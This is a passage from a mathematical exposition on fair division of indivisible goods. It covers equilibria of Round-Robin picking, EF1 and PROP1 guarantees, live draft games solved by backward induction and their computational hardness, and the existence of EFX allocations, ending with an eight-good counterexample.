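$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}v_i(A_j)\ \le\ v_i(A_i)+h_i.$$

By her valuation, the other agents' bundles are therefore worth, on average, at most one good more than hers. The same limit holds for the average of all $n$ bundles, $v_i(M)/n$, which gives PROP1. One bundle can exceed hers by more than this limit only if another is below the limit. With two agents, there is only one other bundle, so the inequality implies EF1. In the counterexample, Ben values Ann's bundle at 24 and Cleo's at 4, an average of 14, which is less than the 15 he assigns to his own.

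For Round-Robin itself, the proof needs only an honest report. Suppose agent $i$ switches to honesty while the others keep their reports, and let $D$ be the resulting allocation. She does not envy anyone who picks after her. An agent $j$ who picks before her makes his first pick before she can influence anything, so he takes the same good as at the equilibrium. She did not have that good there, so it is worth at most $h_i$ to her. The rest of his bundle is worth at most $v_i(D_i)$, by the usual comparison of her pick in each round with his in the next. So every other bundle is worth at most $v_i(D_i)+h_i$, and adding up all $n$ bundles gives

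$$v_i(M)\le n\,v_i(D_i)+(n-1)\,h_i.$$

Her equilibrium report is a best response, so $v_i(A_i)\ge v_i(D_i)$, and the inequality follows.

This argument can break down when the order changes between rounds. Suppose A and B pick in the order A, B, B, A. A values $x,y,z,w$ at 10, 9, 1 and 1, and B ranks them $y,z,w,x$. A's best response is to take $y$ first and $x$ last, which leaves B with the two goods that A values at 1. If A were honest, she would take $x$ first and B would then take $y$, so B's first pick would be worth 9 to A instead of 1.

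The deviation that extended the two-agent result to every recursively balanced sequence avoids this. The agent first takes the goods that she gets at the equilibrium and values above every good she does not get, in the order she gets them there (here $y$, then $x$). She then picks honestly.

She still gets all of these goods if she moves them to the top of her ranking. The only goods taken earlier than before are the ones she takes herself, so on every other agent's turn, the good he used to take is still available. He takes it, or a good he likes better that somebody else used to take before him.

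Once these goods are safe, nothing the others receive is worth more than $h_i$ to her. Each pick she makes while securing them is worth more than $h_i$, and afterwards she always takes the best good left. So each of her picks is worth at least as much to her as any rival's pick in the next round, and the calculation above applies again.

Goldberg and colleagues proved that PROP1 also holds at the equilibria they studied for the turn-by-turn version, so it does not require agents to submit their rankings in advance.

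### Going after the envied bundle

PROP1 does not limit how far ahead one particular agent can be. To find such a limit, suppose Ben envies Ann at an equilibrium. He could instead rank the goods Ann now gets above all others, in decreasing order of value to him. Since he is already playing a best response, the goods he gets now must be worth at least as much to him as those he would get with this ranking.

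The difficulty is that the other agents may react. If Ben takes a good from Ann, she takes something else, which may make a third agent choose differently, and so on. To keep track of these changes, we compare the equilibrium run with the deviating run, turn by turn. A good is *displaced* if it is gone in the deviating run but still available in the equilibrium run.

Displaced goods behave like the leftovers in the proof that lying can at most double an agent's value. Here the deviating run plays the role of the honest run, and the equilibrium run plays the role of the lying run. Each of Ben's turns adds at most one displaced good, and the other agents' turns can only replace one displaced good with another.

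Suppose first that Ben values all of Ann's $q$ goods at 1. After his first $r$ turns, at most $r$ goods are displaced. Before his next turn, Ann has had at most $r+1$ turns in the equilibrium run, so at most $r+1$ of her goods are gone in that run. At most $r+(r+1)=2r+1$ of them are therefore gone in the deviating run. Ben can take another of her goods whenever $2r+1<q$, so he ends up with at least $(q-1)/2$ of them.

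We get the factor 1/2 because, in each round, Ben takes one of Ann's goods and another can go to somebody else, so he is sure of only every other good. The 1 we subtract from $q$ accounts for the good Ann may take before Ben's first turn, and EF1 disregards one good anyway.

When Ann's goods have different values to Ben, it is not enough to count them. Amanatidis and colleagues instead use a *potential function*, a single number that they update after every turn. Let $R$ be the set of goods left in the equilibrium run and $S$ the set left in the deviating run. Let $A$ be Ann's equilibrium bundle, and let $w(g)$ be Ben's value for $g$ if it is in $A$, and 0 otherwise. The potential is

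$$\Phi=v_{\text{Ben}}(A\setminus R)+\sum_{g\in R\setminus S}\max\{\lambda,\,w(g)\}.$$

The first term is Ben's value for the goods Ann has collected so far at the equilibrium. Each displaced good adds at least $\lambda$ to the sum. At the start, $\lambda$ is $h$, Ben's value for the best good in $A$. Just before his $r$th turn in the deviating run, it drops to $x_r$, his value for the good from $A$ that he is about to take, or to 0 if none is left.

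| Whose turn | Largest possible increase in $\Phi$ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's $r$th | $x_r$ | He displaces at most one good, at a price of $x_r$ |
| Ann's first | $h$ | $\lambda$ is at most $h$ |
| Ann's $(r+1)$th | $x_r$ | Ben has already had at least $r$ turns, so $\lambda$ is at most $x_r$ |
| Anyone else's | 0 | A displaced good priced at $\lambda$ or more makes way for one priced at $\lambda$ |

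The potential starts at 0. When all goods are gone, no displaced goods remain, so it equals Ben's value for the whole of $A$. Adding up the increases, with $k$ as the number of Ben's turns, gives

$$v_{\text{Ben}}(A)\ \le\ h+2\,(x_1+\dots+x_k).$$

Each $x_r$ appears twice, once for Ben's own pick and once for Ann's next one. The sum $x_1+\dots+x_k$ is at most the value Ben gets by deviating, which is at most the value of his equilibrium bundle. So after we remove the good worth $h$, Ann's bundle is worth at most twice as much to Ben as his own.

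In the eight-good example, the bound guarantees Ben at least $(24-8)/2=8$. If he tries to take Ann's goods, he gets only one of them, worth exactly 8, but he can use his other turns to take goods worth 7 in total. The proof ignores such goods, which suggests that the true guarantee may be higher than 1/2.

### Equilibria that approach 2/3

Amanatidis and colleagues built an example for each whole number $k\ge 4$ to show how much envy there can be in an equilibrium. Each example has $k+1$ agents and $k(k+1)$ goods, so every agent gets exactly $k$ goods.

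For $k=4$, the agents are Ann, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve, in picking order. Four goods are named after each agent, such as $a_1,\dots,a_4$ for Ann. Ben values each of Ann's goods at 3, each of his own at 2, and the rest at 0. The others value all goods equally, so they cannot gain by changing their reports. The reports begin as follows, and the remaining goods can come in any order.

| Agent | Report |
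|---|---|
| Ann | $a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4,b_1,b_2,b_3,b_4,\dots$ |
| Ben | $b_1,b_2,b_3,b_4,\dots$ |
| Cleo | $b_1,c_1,c_2,c_3,c_4,\dots$ |
| Dan | $d_1,b_2,d_2,d_3,d_4,\dots$ |
| Eve | $e_1,e_2,b_3,e_3,e_4,\dots$ |

With these reports, each agent gets the goods labeled with their own initial. Ben values his own bundle at 8 and Ann's at 12, or 9 without the good he values most in it, so the allocation is only 8/9-EF1.

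Cleo, Dan and Eve deter Ben from going after Ann's goods by threatening to take his. Cleo takes $b_1$ if Ben leaves it in round 1, Dan takes $b_2$ if it is still there in round 2, and Eve takes $b_3$ if it is still there in round 3.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $d_1$ | $e_1$ |
| 2 | $a_3$ | $a_4$ | $c_1$ | $b_2$ | $e_2$ |
| 3 | $b_3$ | $b_4$ | $c_2$ | $d_2$ | $e_3$ |

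In the last round, only goods worth nothing to Ben are left. He has gained two goods worth 3 each and lost three worth 2 each, so his bundle is still worth 8. If Cleo and Dan had not taken $b_1$ and $b_2$, he could have taken two of his own goods in rounds 3 and 4, for a total of 10.

The same exchange rate limits every deviation for every $k$. Suppose Ben takes $t$ of Ann's goods and Ann takes $s$, so $s+t\le k$. Ann picks before Ben and takes one of her goods in every round until they run out, so Ben must take his $t$ of them during the first $s$ rounds. That leaves him at most $s-t$ turns in those rounds for his own goods.

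By the end of round $s$, the goods $b_1,\dots,b_s$ are gone, because each helper takes her or his target on time if Ben has not. At most $k-s$ of Ben's goods remain. Ann now goes after these too, and she picks first in each round, so Ben gets at most half of them. The number of his own goods that he gets is therefore at most

$$(s-t)+\frac{k-s}{2}=\frac{k+s}{2}-t\ \le\ k-\frac{3t}{2},$$

where the last step uses $s\le k-t$. He loses at least three of his own goods, worth 6 in total, for every two of Ann's that he takes, which are also worth 6. No report can improve on the one he has.

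At the equilibrium, Ben's bundle is worth $2k$ to him, and Ann's is worth $3(k-1)$ after one good is removed. The allocation is therefore no better than α-EF1 with

$$\alpha=\frac{2k}{3(k-1)}=\frac23+\frac{2}{3(k-1)}.$$

| $k$ | Agents | Goods | Ben's bundle | Ann's bundle without one good | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 8 | 9 | 8/9 ≈ 0.889 |
| 10 | 11 | 110 | 20 | 27 | 20/27 ≈ 0.741 |
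| 100 | 101 | 10,100 | 200 | 297 | 0.673 |

The ratio approaches 2/3 as $k$ grows, so no fraction above 2/3 holds for every equilibrium. The example does not need goods worth 0. Ben always gets $k$ goods, so adding the same small amount to his value for every good raises the value of every bundle he can get by the same amount. The example does not need the other agents to be indifferent either, because they would keep the same reports if they valued the goods with their own initials above all others.

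### The gap between 1/2 and 2/3

Nobody knows the exact fraction in this range. When $k=100$ and Ben goes after Ann's goods, he gets 50 of them, so the proof's estimate that he is sure of only half is accurate here. These goods are worth 150 to him. He also gets 25 of his own goods, worth another 50, so he needs a bundle worth 200 to be content with his report. The ratio could fall to 1/2 only if Ben got almost nothing from the turns he does not spend on Ann's goods.

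The answer may also depend on the number of agents. With two, every equilibrium is EF1. With three, the worst known example is the one with eight goods, which has a ratio of 15/16. The ratio in the family above approaches 2/3 only as the number of agents grows. A picking order that changes between rounds might also allow more envy, since the proof of the 1/2 bound works for any recursively balanced sequence, while the examples near 2/3 use the same order in every round.

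### Agents who only come close to a best response

With many agents, finding an exact best response may be too hard, so agents may settle for an approximate one. At an α-approximate equilibrium, the same deviations prove that the allocation is α/2-EF1, and that one more good would bring each agent to at least a fraction α of her proportional share. For example, if every agent gets at least 90% of what her best response would give her, the allocation is 0.45-EF1.

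For two agents, the 2023 paper by Amanatidis and colleagues gives a better fraction, $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, and shows that it cannot be raised. Suppose Ann and Ben both value five goods at 6, 3, 3, 1 and 1. Ann picks first and is honest, while Ben ranks the two goods worth 1 on top. Ann gets 6, 3 and 3, and Ben gets the other two, worth 2 in total. He could have had 4 by taking a good worth 3 first, so he gets half of his best possible value. Ann's bundle is worth 6 to him without its best good, so the allocation is 1/3-EF1, which matches the formula at $\alpha=1/2$.

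These fractions describe the worst case. Since lying can at most double an agent's value under Round-Robin, honest reports always form a 1/2-approximate equilibrium. For such an equilibrium, the general formula guarantees only 1/4-EF1, although honest reports produce full EF1.

### Values that are not additive

The 2023 paper also covers agents whose values are not additive. Its proof uses a different deviation, in which Ben picks honestly instead of going after Ann's goods, but gives the same factor of 2.

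At the equilibrium, Ann gets at most $2(r-1)$ of the goods that, when Ben is honest, are taken from his first turn until just before his $r$th. This is because by Ben's $r$th turn she has had $r-1$ turns since his first, and at most $r-1$ of these goods are still available for her to take later. Suppose we set aside one of Ann's goods, list the rest in the order they are taken when Ben is honest, and deal them alternately into two piles. The $r$th good in each pile is then still available at Ben's $r$th honest turn, so he likes his own pick at least as much. Each pile is therefore worth at most as much to him as his honest bundle.

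If values are subadditive as well as cancelable, Ann's goods are worth at most the sum of the two piles, which gives α/2-EF1. For submodular values, Ben's honest pick is the good that adds most to what he already has. The comparison then covers only what each of Ann's goods would add to his honest bundle, so we must count that bundle once more, which makes three bundles instead of two and gives α/3-EF1.

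| Values | Guaranteed at every α-approximate equilibrium | No guarantee can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, two agents | $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$-EF1 | $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ |
| Additive | $\alpha/2$-EF1 | the smaller of 2/3 and $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ |
| Subadditive and cancelable | $\alpha/2$-EF1 | the smaller of 2/3 and $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ |
| Submodular | $\alpha/3$-EF1 | $\alpha/2$ |

Without subadditivity, an equilibrium for cancelable values can be arbitrarily far from EF1. In the eight-good counterexample, suppose Ben's value for each bundle changes from $s$ to $1000^s-1$. These values are cancelable, and Ben prefers the same bundles as before, so the reports are still an equilibrium. But even after one good is removed from Ann's bundle, Ben values his own at only about a thousandth of hers, and a large enough base in place of 1,000 makes this fraction as small as we like.

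The bluff profile is a 1/2-approximate equilibrium, so the general bound for submodular values gives only 1/6-EF1, but its outcome is 1/2-EF1. Since all the others submit the same list, Ben can take Ann's goods one by one. Some of the others then pick different goods, but by his next turn the same goods are left as if he had not deviated. He can therefore get everything Ann has, except perhaps her first good. If that were worth more than twice his own bundle, he could more than double his value, which is impossible at a 1/2-approximate equilibrium.

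### What an agent can still complain of

An agent at a 1/2-EF1 and PROP1 allocation may still have much less than her maximin share. Amanatidis and colleagues showed in 2018 that an α-EF1 allocation guarantees only the fraction

$$\frac{\alpha}{n-1+\alpha}$$

of the maximin share, which is $1/(2n-1)$ for $\alpha=1/2$. At an equilibrium of Round-Robin, she is sure of more. An honest report gives her a bundle that is EF1 from her point of view whatever the others report, and so at least $1/n$ of her maximin share. Her best response cannot give her less. For ten siblings, this raises the guarantee from 1/19 to 1/10.

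No larger guarantee is possible with three agents. In the earlier example with two large goods and three small ones, Cleo picks last and gets one small good, a third of her maximin share. If Ann and Ben have the same values as Cleo, the honest reports are also the bluff profile, so this allocation occurs at an equilibrium. It is fully EF1 and PROP1, so the failure of the 2021 theorem does not explain her small share.

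The 2004 algorithm that gives each good to an agent nobody envies would treat Cleo better. If all three are honest and choose their own goods, she gets all three small goods, because the others do not envy her. In a May 2026 paper, Amanatidis and colleagues proved that in the versions of this algorithm where agents choose their goods, an agent who plays a best response gets at least $n/(2n-1)$ of her maximin share. For ten siblings, that is 10/19, more than five times Round-Robin's guarantee. But these versions can have equilibria where one agent gets nothing while another gets two goods she wants, which cannot happen under Round-Robin because its equilibria are 1/2-EF1.

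Ben's complaint in the 110-good example is different. Most of the goods are worthless to him, so his proportional share is only 50/11, and his bundle is worth 20 to him, more than four times that. He objects only that Ann's bundle is worth more to him than his own. If they pooled their goods and split them equally by his values, each half would be worth 25 to him. An equilibrium with an EF1 outcome also exists, but Ben cannot reach it alone because his report is already a best response. The other ten agents have no reason to help him, since each of them gets ten equally valuable goods whatever they report.

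## What changes when goods are picked turn by turn in view of everyone?

In the equilibria described so far, agents submit their rankings in advance and cannot react to each other's picks. In the annual drafts of the American football, basketball and ice hockey leagues, teams take turns choosing new players, and each team can react to all the earlier picks because it knows them when its turn comes. The football draft has seven rounds, and the reigning champion picks last, as TU Delft's *Applications to Athletics* (2010) explains. Teams also trade their turns. Goldberg and colleagues mention that the New Orleans Pelicans sold the 53rd pick of the 2021 basketball draft for 2 million dollars. Chernulich and Yenmez's *Who Picks First?* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which friends share a season ticket and take turns picking games.

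In the turn-by-turn version, an agent's strategy names a pick for every position she could face. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per agent, that remain best responses from every position, including positions that never arise if everyone follows these strategies. Such an equilibrium always exists, and we can find one by *backward induction*. We work out what the last agent to pick would do in each possible position, then what the agent before her would do, knowing this, and so on back to the first turn.

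### Threats that nobody would carry out

Take the goods x, y and z again, with A picking first and last. A values them at 3, 2 and 1, and B values them at 1, 3 and 2.

| A's first pick | B's best reply | A's last good | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | z | 4 | 3 |
| y | z | x | 5 | 2 |
| z | y | x | 4 | 3 |

A therefore takes y first and gets 5. In the reporting version, B could prevent this by ranking x first, as in the bluff profile. In live picking, B can still announce that he will take x, but this threat is not *credible* because once A has taken y, B will take z, worth 2 to him, rather than x, worth 1.

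If both agents plan always to take the first remaining good in alphabetical order, their plans are still a Nash equilibrium of the live game, because A takes x first and B never has to carry out the threat to take x if A leaves it. The plans are not subgame-perfect, because B would do better to take z if only x and z were left.

B's threat would be credible if he cared about keeping x from A. Rival teams may want each other to be weak, so suppose each agent wants to maximise her own total minus the other's. Once A has y, B loses by 2 points if he takes x and by 3 if he takes z, so he takes x. Kohler and Chandrasekaran (1971), in *A Class of Sequential Games*, studied such rivals and named the professional football draft as an application. They proved that each rival should take the remaining good with the largest sum of the two agents' values. Here the sums are 4, 5 and 3, so the order of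 picks is y, x, z.

In 2004, Steven Brams and Todd Kaplan proposed a rule that makes the threat credible even when agents care only about their own goods. An agent who picks a good may offer to swap it for one that the other agent already holds, and the agents settle these offers at the end, starting with the latest. If A takes y, B can take x and offer it for y. A accepts because she prefers x, so she ends up with x and z, as she would by picking honestly. *Strategic Behavior when Allocating Indivisible Goods Sequentially* (Kalinowski, Narodytska and colleagues, 2013) proves that with this rule, the equilibrium outcome for two agents is the honest allocation under any picking order. It leaves open how to achieve this with three or more agents.

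Backward induction requires A to know B's values and to trust him to act on them. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) cites a theorem by Robert Aumann that agents reach the outcome of backward induction if their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Real drafts do not meet these conditions. The TU Delft lecture quotes a 2008 newspaper report that, in the days before the football draft, some teams pretended to be interested in players they did not want and ignored the ones they wanted most.

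### Two agents: start from the last turn

With two additive agents, Kohler and Chandrasekaran's method finds the equilibrium without examining every position. It works backwards from the last turn, crossing out a good with each turn, as in Aziz and colleagues' crossout profile for the reporting version. Whoever has the last turn can leave the good the other agent likes least until then, because the other agent will never take it while any other good is left.

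Ann and Ben could keep revising their rankings forever in the reporting version. Ann values the car at 4, the desk at 3, the lamp at 2 and the clock at 1. Ben values the desk at 4, the clock at 3, the car at 2 and the lamp at 1. Ann picks first, and each has two turns.

| Turn, from the last | Agent | Good | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ben | clock | Ann likes it least |
| 3 | Ann | lamp | Ben likes it least among the other three |
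| 2 | Ben | desk | Ann likes it less than the car |
| 1 | Ann | car | it is the only good left |

Ann gets the car and the lamp, worth 6 to her, and Ben gets the desk and the clock, worth 7 to him. If Ann took the desk first, hoping to get the car later, Ben would take the car, and she would end up with the desk and the lamp, worth 5 to her.

*How to make the most of a shared meal* (Levine and Stange, 2011) gives a short proof that the method works for two diners eating from one platter. When both follow the method, Ben gets exactly the goods that we cross out because Ann likes them least. Suppose Ann instead picks some other good $g$ first, and both follow the method from then on. Ben has the same number of turns, so we cross out the same number of goods on Ann's ranking. If Ann likes each good crossed out now at least as much as the corresponding one before, then Ben's bundle is worth at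 least as much to her as before, so hers is worth at most as much.

To prove this condition, suppose that removing $g$ makes some step cross out a good lower in the relevant agent's ranking than before. Let $k$ be the first such step, and let $h$ be the good it crosses out when $g$ is removed. In the original run, step $k$ crossed out a good ranked higher than $h$, so $h$ must have been crossed out at an earlier step $j$. In the run without $g$, $h$ was still available at step $j$, but the method crossed out a different good, which must be lower than $h$ in the ranking of the agent for step $j$. So step $j$ also crossed out a lower good than before, which contradicts the choice of $k$.

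A single departure from the method therefore never increases an agent's total value. If she plans several departures, we can undo them one at a time, starting with the last, without reducing that total.

The proof uses only the agents' rankings, so it does not matter how much more Ann likes the car than the desk. Kalinowski and colleagues extended the method to every picking order for two agents and proved that the equilibrium allocation is unique if neither agent is indifferent between any two goods.

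The outcome is usually close to efficient. Levine and Stange generated 10,000 random divisions of 16 goods. In 672 of them, they found another allocation that would have made one agent better off without making the other worse off, but no agent could have gained as much as 8%.

### Three agents can all lose

The two-agent method does not carry over to three agents, because an agent can no longer predict who will take a good she leaves. Strategic picking can then hurt everyone, as in an example that Brams and Philip Straffin published in 1979. *Optimal Drafting in Professional Sports* (Austin, 2015) describes this example, which has the same rankings and picking order as the reporting-version example in which an equilibrium left all three agents worse off than honesty. The equilibrium of live picking also gives the same bundles. Agent 1 gets a and c instead of the a and b she would get under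 honesty, agent 2 gets b and e instead of e and f, and agent 3 gets d and f instead of c and d.

Agent 1 ranks the goods in alphabetical order. If she honestly takes a first, agent 2 takes b, agent 3 takes c, and agent 1 gets d on her second turn. She therefore takes c first, because a will still be there later. In the reporting version, the agents could also get the honest bundles by submitting the bluff profile, but in live picking every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the worse bundles.

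Austin notes two remedies. The agents could trade afterwards, with b going to agent 1, f to agent 2 and c to agent 3. Or agent 1 could give up the first turn and pick last in each round, after agents 2 and 3. In equilibrium, everyone would then get their honest bundle, so agent 1 does better picking last than picking first.

Changing the picking order does not, in general, stop agents from picking strategically. Chernulich and Yenmez proved that if at least two agents get more than one good each, then under every picking order that guarantees EF1, some agent can gain by misreporting her ranking, for some rankings of the goods. The bundle she gets by lying is better when the two bundles are compared item by item, so she gains however much she values each good.

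### How fair is the outcome?

For two additive agents, Goldberg and colleagues proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is EF1. The argument from the reporting version still works, because an honest first picker gets at least $1/n$ of her total value however the others respond to her picks.

The same idea shows that every equilibrium is PROP1, for any number of additive agents. Let $h$ be the value to agent $i$ of the best good that somebody picks before her first turn. At most $i-1$ goods are gone by then, and she can secure $1/n$ of the rest by picking honestly, so

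$$v_i(A_i)+h\ \ge\ \frac{v_i(M)-(i-1)h}{n}+h\ \ge\ \frac{v_i(M)}{n}.$$

With three agents, EF1 can fail at every equilibrium. In this example from Goldberg and colleagues, agents A, B and C pick in that order and have three turns each.

| Good | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 19 | 2 | 13 |
| $a_2$ | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| $a_3$ | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| $a_4$ | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| $a_5$ | 0 | 3 | 5 |
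| $a_6$ | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| $a_7$ | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| $a_8$ | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| $a_9$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

They searched the whole game by computer and found a single equilibrium allocation, shown here next to the honest one.

| | Live equilibrium | Value | All honest | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $a_1,a_2,a_8$ | 40 | $a_1,a_2,a_4$ | 42 |
| B | $a_3,a_6,a_9$ | 12 | $a_3,a_5,a_6$ | 14 |
| C | $a_4,a_5,a_7$ | 26 | $a_7,a_8,a_9$ | 25 |

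C values A's equilibrium bundle at 41. Whichever good we remove, at least 27 remains, and C has only 26, so the allocation is not EF1. C gets one point more than he would if everyone were honest, but EF1 fails for him because A now holds $a_8$, which is worth only 1 to her but 14 to him, instead of $a_4$. The outcome stays the same after tiny changes to the values that make every two bundles differ in value, so the example does not depend on ties.

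The allocation is 26/27-EF1, so the violation is slight. But Goldberg and colleagues do not prove that live equilibria with three or more agents always reach some fixed fraction of EF1. The proof that every equilibrium of the reporting version is 1/2-EF1 does not apply to live picking, because it assumes that the others keep their rankings when one agent deviates, whereas live pickers can respond to the deviation in their later picks.

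Goldberg and colleagues relied on the refuted claim when they contrasted the live version with the reporting version, but a narrower difference remains. The correction by Amanatidis and colleagues confirms that the reporting version always has at least one EF1 equilibrium, the bluff profile, while the live version may have none. In the nine-good example, the bluff profile gives the honest bundles shown above.

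The bluff profile works because agents are bound by the rankings they submit, so their threats need not be credible. The same commitment can also keep an unfair allocation stable. In the version of the eight-good counterexample without ties, Cleo likes p and q best, but her submitted ranking puts x and y above q, which keeps Ben from gaining by taking b first. In live picking, she would take q on her last turn because it is her favorite of the goods left. Ben could then get b and two of x, y and z, worth 18.2 to him instead of 15.3. Live picking therefore rules out this unfair equilibrium as well as some fair ones.

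### An agent who decides for the others

A live game can also have several equilibrium outcomes, and one agent may be able to choose between them without reducing her own value. In another example from Goldberg and colleagues, A, B and C have two turns each.

| | u | v | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 16 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 16 | 1 |

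A gets u and w at every equilibrium, but the order in which she takes them affects what B and C get. If she takes u first, she could take v on her next turn, so B has to take v immediately. C then takes x, and the last three picks are w, y and z. If A takes w first, she still needs u, so B can leave v for later and take x, C's favourite. C has to settle for y, and A, B and C then take u, v and z.

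| A's first pick | A's total | B's total | C's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 40 | 34 | 33 |
| w | 40 | 40 | 17 |

C would have good reason to pay A to pick u first, although the procedure uses no money. The values are different powers of two, so no agent values two different bundles equally, and the two outcomes do not come from indifference between bundles. Goldberg and colleagues combined copies of this example, scaling the values so that each copy matters more than all the earlier ones together. Each copy doubles the number of equilibrium allocations, so ten copies, with 60 goods, have at least 1,024.

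To predict who gets what in such a game, three agents need to know each other's exact values, not only that everyone plays an equilibrium. In an example from Kalinowski and colleagues, restated with household goods, Ann picks first and last, and Ben and Cleo pick once each in between. Ann and Cleo rank the goods car, clock, desk, lamp, and Ben ranks them desk, lamp, car, clock. If Ann starts with the car, Ben takes the desk and Cleo the clock, leaving Ann the lamp. If she starts with the desk, Ben takes the lamp and Cleo the car, leaving Ann the clock. If Ann values the car, clock, desk and lamp at 9, 4, 1 and 0, she prefers the car and the lamp, worth 9, to the desk and the clock, worth 5. If she values them at 5, 4, 3 and 0, she prefers the desk and the clock, worth 7, to the car and the lamp, worth 5.

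### Can agents work out the equilibrium?

Three goods can be picked in six different orders, but 30 goods can be picked in about $2.7\times10^{32}$. A fast method that works for all values is known only for two agents with additive valuations.

| Agents | Values | Finding a live equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | additive | fast |
| 3, or any larger fixed number | additive | open |
| no limit on the number | additive | PSPACE-hard |
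| 2 | one additive, one submodular | PSPACE-hard |
| 11 | OXS | NP-hard |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, including all of NP. Kalinowski and colleagues proved the result for additive agents, and Goldberg and colleagues proved the last two in the table. By contrast, computing the bluff profile for the reporting version takes a single run of the procedure for any number of additive agents.

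Goldberg and colleagues' proof for two agents turns the division into a game on a logical formula. A sets some of the variables and tries to make the formula true, while B sets the others and tries to make it false. Each variable has three goods: "true", "false" and a spare. These are worth so much more than the goods for later variables that the agents have to deal with one variable at a time.

1. A takes "true" or "false" for the first variable. B takes the other, and A takes the spare.
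2. B now has the first pick for the second variable. If he takes "true", A has to take "false", and he takes the spare. He has therefore set this variable for A.
3. They continue in this way, so A's goods give a value to every variable, half of them chosen by her and half by B.
4. Two goods remain, and A picks first. She values one of them, the prize, slightly more than the other if her goods make the formula true, and slightly less if they do not.

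B prefers the prize, so he tries to make the formula false. A gets the prize at equilibrium exactly when she can make the formula true whatever B does, so finding the equilibrium is as hard as deciding whether she can. A's values have to be submodular rather than additive because the value of the prize depends on her other goods.

OXS values are closer to additive ones and arise in team sports. Each player has a value in each position, and a squad is worth the highest total it can reach by assigning one player per position, so a second goalkeeper may add nothing. Finding an equilibrium is NP-hard with 11 agents who have OXS values.

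Kalinowski and colleagues left open in 2013 whether optimal picks can be computed quickly for a fixed number of three or more additive agents, and the question was still open in September 2026. They found a fast method for cases where the agents disagree about the values of only a few goods. Once those goods are gone, honest picking is optimal, so the method only has to work out when the agents should take them. With 2 disputed goods and 28 that everyone values alike, it needs on the order of 44,000 steps.

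Professional drafts have 30 or more teams and hundreds of players, and Austin considers it futile to apply such simple tactics to them. Levine and Stange quote a slogan about hard-to-compute equilibria, "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market". The EF1 violation in the nine-good example is therefore more relevant to a division among three heirs, who could search the whole game by computer, than to a league draft.

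## Can EFX be achieved with strategic agents?

Some equilibria of Round-Robin violate EF1, but an EF1 allocation always exists. EFX is harder to achieve because, for some agents' valuations, no EFX allocation exists. Ioannis Caragiannis, who helped name EFX, calls it "the property that we have that is closest to fairness" in Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026). A mechanism can guarantee EFX in equilibrium only if EFX allocations exist, so we start with agents whose values are known.

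### When does an EFX allocation exist?

With two agents, one agent can divide the goods into two bundles, either of which she would accept under EFX, and the other then chooses. Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn proved in 2020 that an EFX allocation always exists for three agents with additive values. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 2026) lists most of the other known cases. In the table, "any" values means only that adding goods never makes a bundle worse.

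| Agents | Values | Goods | Does an EFX allocation always exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | any number | yes |
| 3 | additive | any number | yes |
| 4 | additive | up to 9 | yes |
| any number | additive, with at most three different valuations among the agents | any number | yes |
| $n$ | any | up to $n+3$ | yes |
| 4 or more | additive | all other cases | open |
| $n\ge 3$ | submodular | $n+5$ or more | no |

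*Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (HV, 2026) raised the best guarantee for any number of additive agents from 0.618-EFX to about 0.648-EFX in November 2026. HV developed the proof with the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra, and the proof checker Lean has verified that such allocations exist. The algorithm first gives each agent one good, choosing the assignment with the largest product of values. It then allocates the remaining goods, sometimes taking back goods already handed out. For up to eight agents, 2/3-EFX allocations exist. For four additive agents, there is an exact EFX allocation that leaves out at most one good.

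As of late November 2026, it was still unknown whether an exact EFX allocation always exists for four or more agents with additive valuations. Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* lists this as an open problem and asks for a counterexample. In 2026, He and Tao found counterexamples for *chores*, which are items that agents would rather not receive, for every number of agents from four up. Their result does not carry over to goods.

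### Three agents and eight goods

*EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example with three agents, Ann, Ben and Cleo, and eight goods in which every allocation violates EFX. The goods are two A-goods, two B-goods, two C-goods, and single goods x and y. Ann's letter is A, Ben's is B and Cleo's is C. Ann values a bundle according to the highest row of this table that applies.

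| The bundle contains | Value to Ann |
|---|---|
| B, C and x | 7 |
| A and y | 6 |
| B and C | 5 |
| A and x | 4 |
| B and y, or C and y | 3 |
| A and B, or A and C | 2 |
| anything else | 1 |

An empty bundle is worth 0. Ben and Cleo have the same table, with their own letter in place of A and the other two letters in place of B and C. So Ben's favourite pair is B and y, and his favourite triple is A, C and x.

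Suppose first that the top row does not exist, so that only pairs matter. Every agent then needs at least two goods. If one agent has fewer, another has at least four, and after the removal of some good, that bundle still contains a pair worth more than 1 to the first agent. A longer check of cases leaves only one EFX allocation, apart from those we get by renaming the agents and their letters together:

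- Ann has A and y, worth 6 to her.
- Ben has B, C, C and x, worth 4 to him.
- Cleo has A and B, worth 5 to her.

Now we restore the top row. Removing one C from Ben's bundle leaves B, C and x, worth 7 to Ann, so this allocation is no longer EFX.

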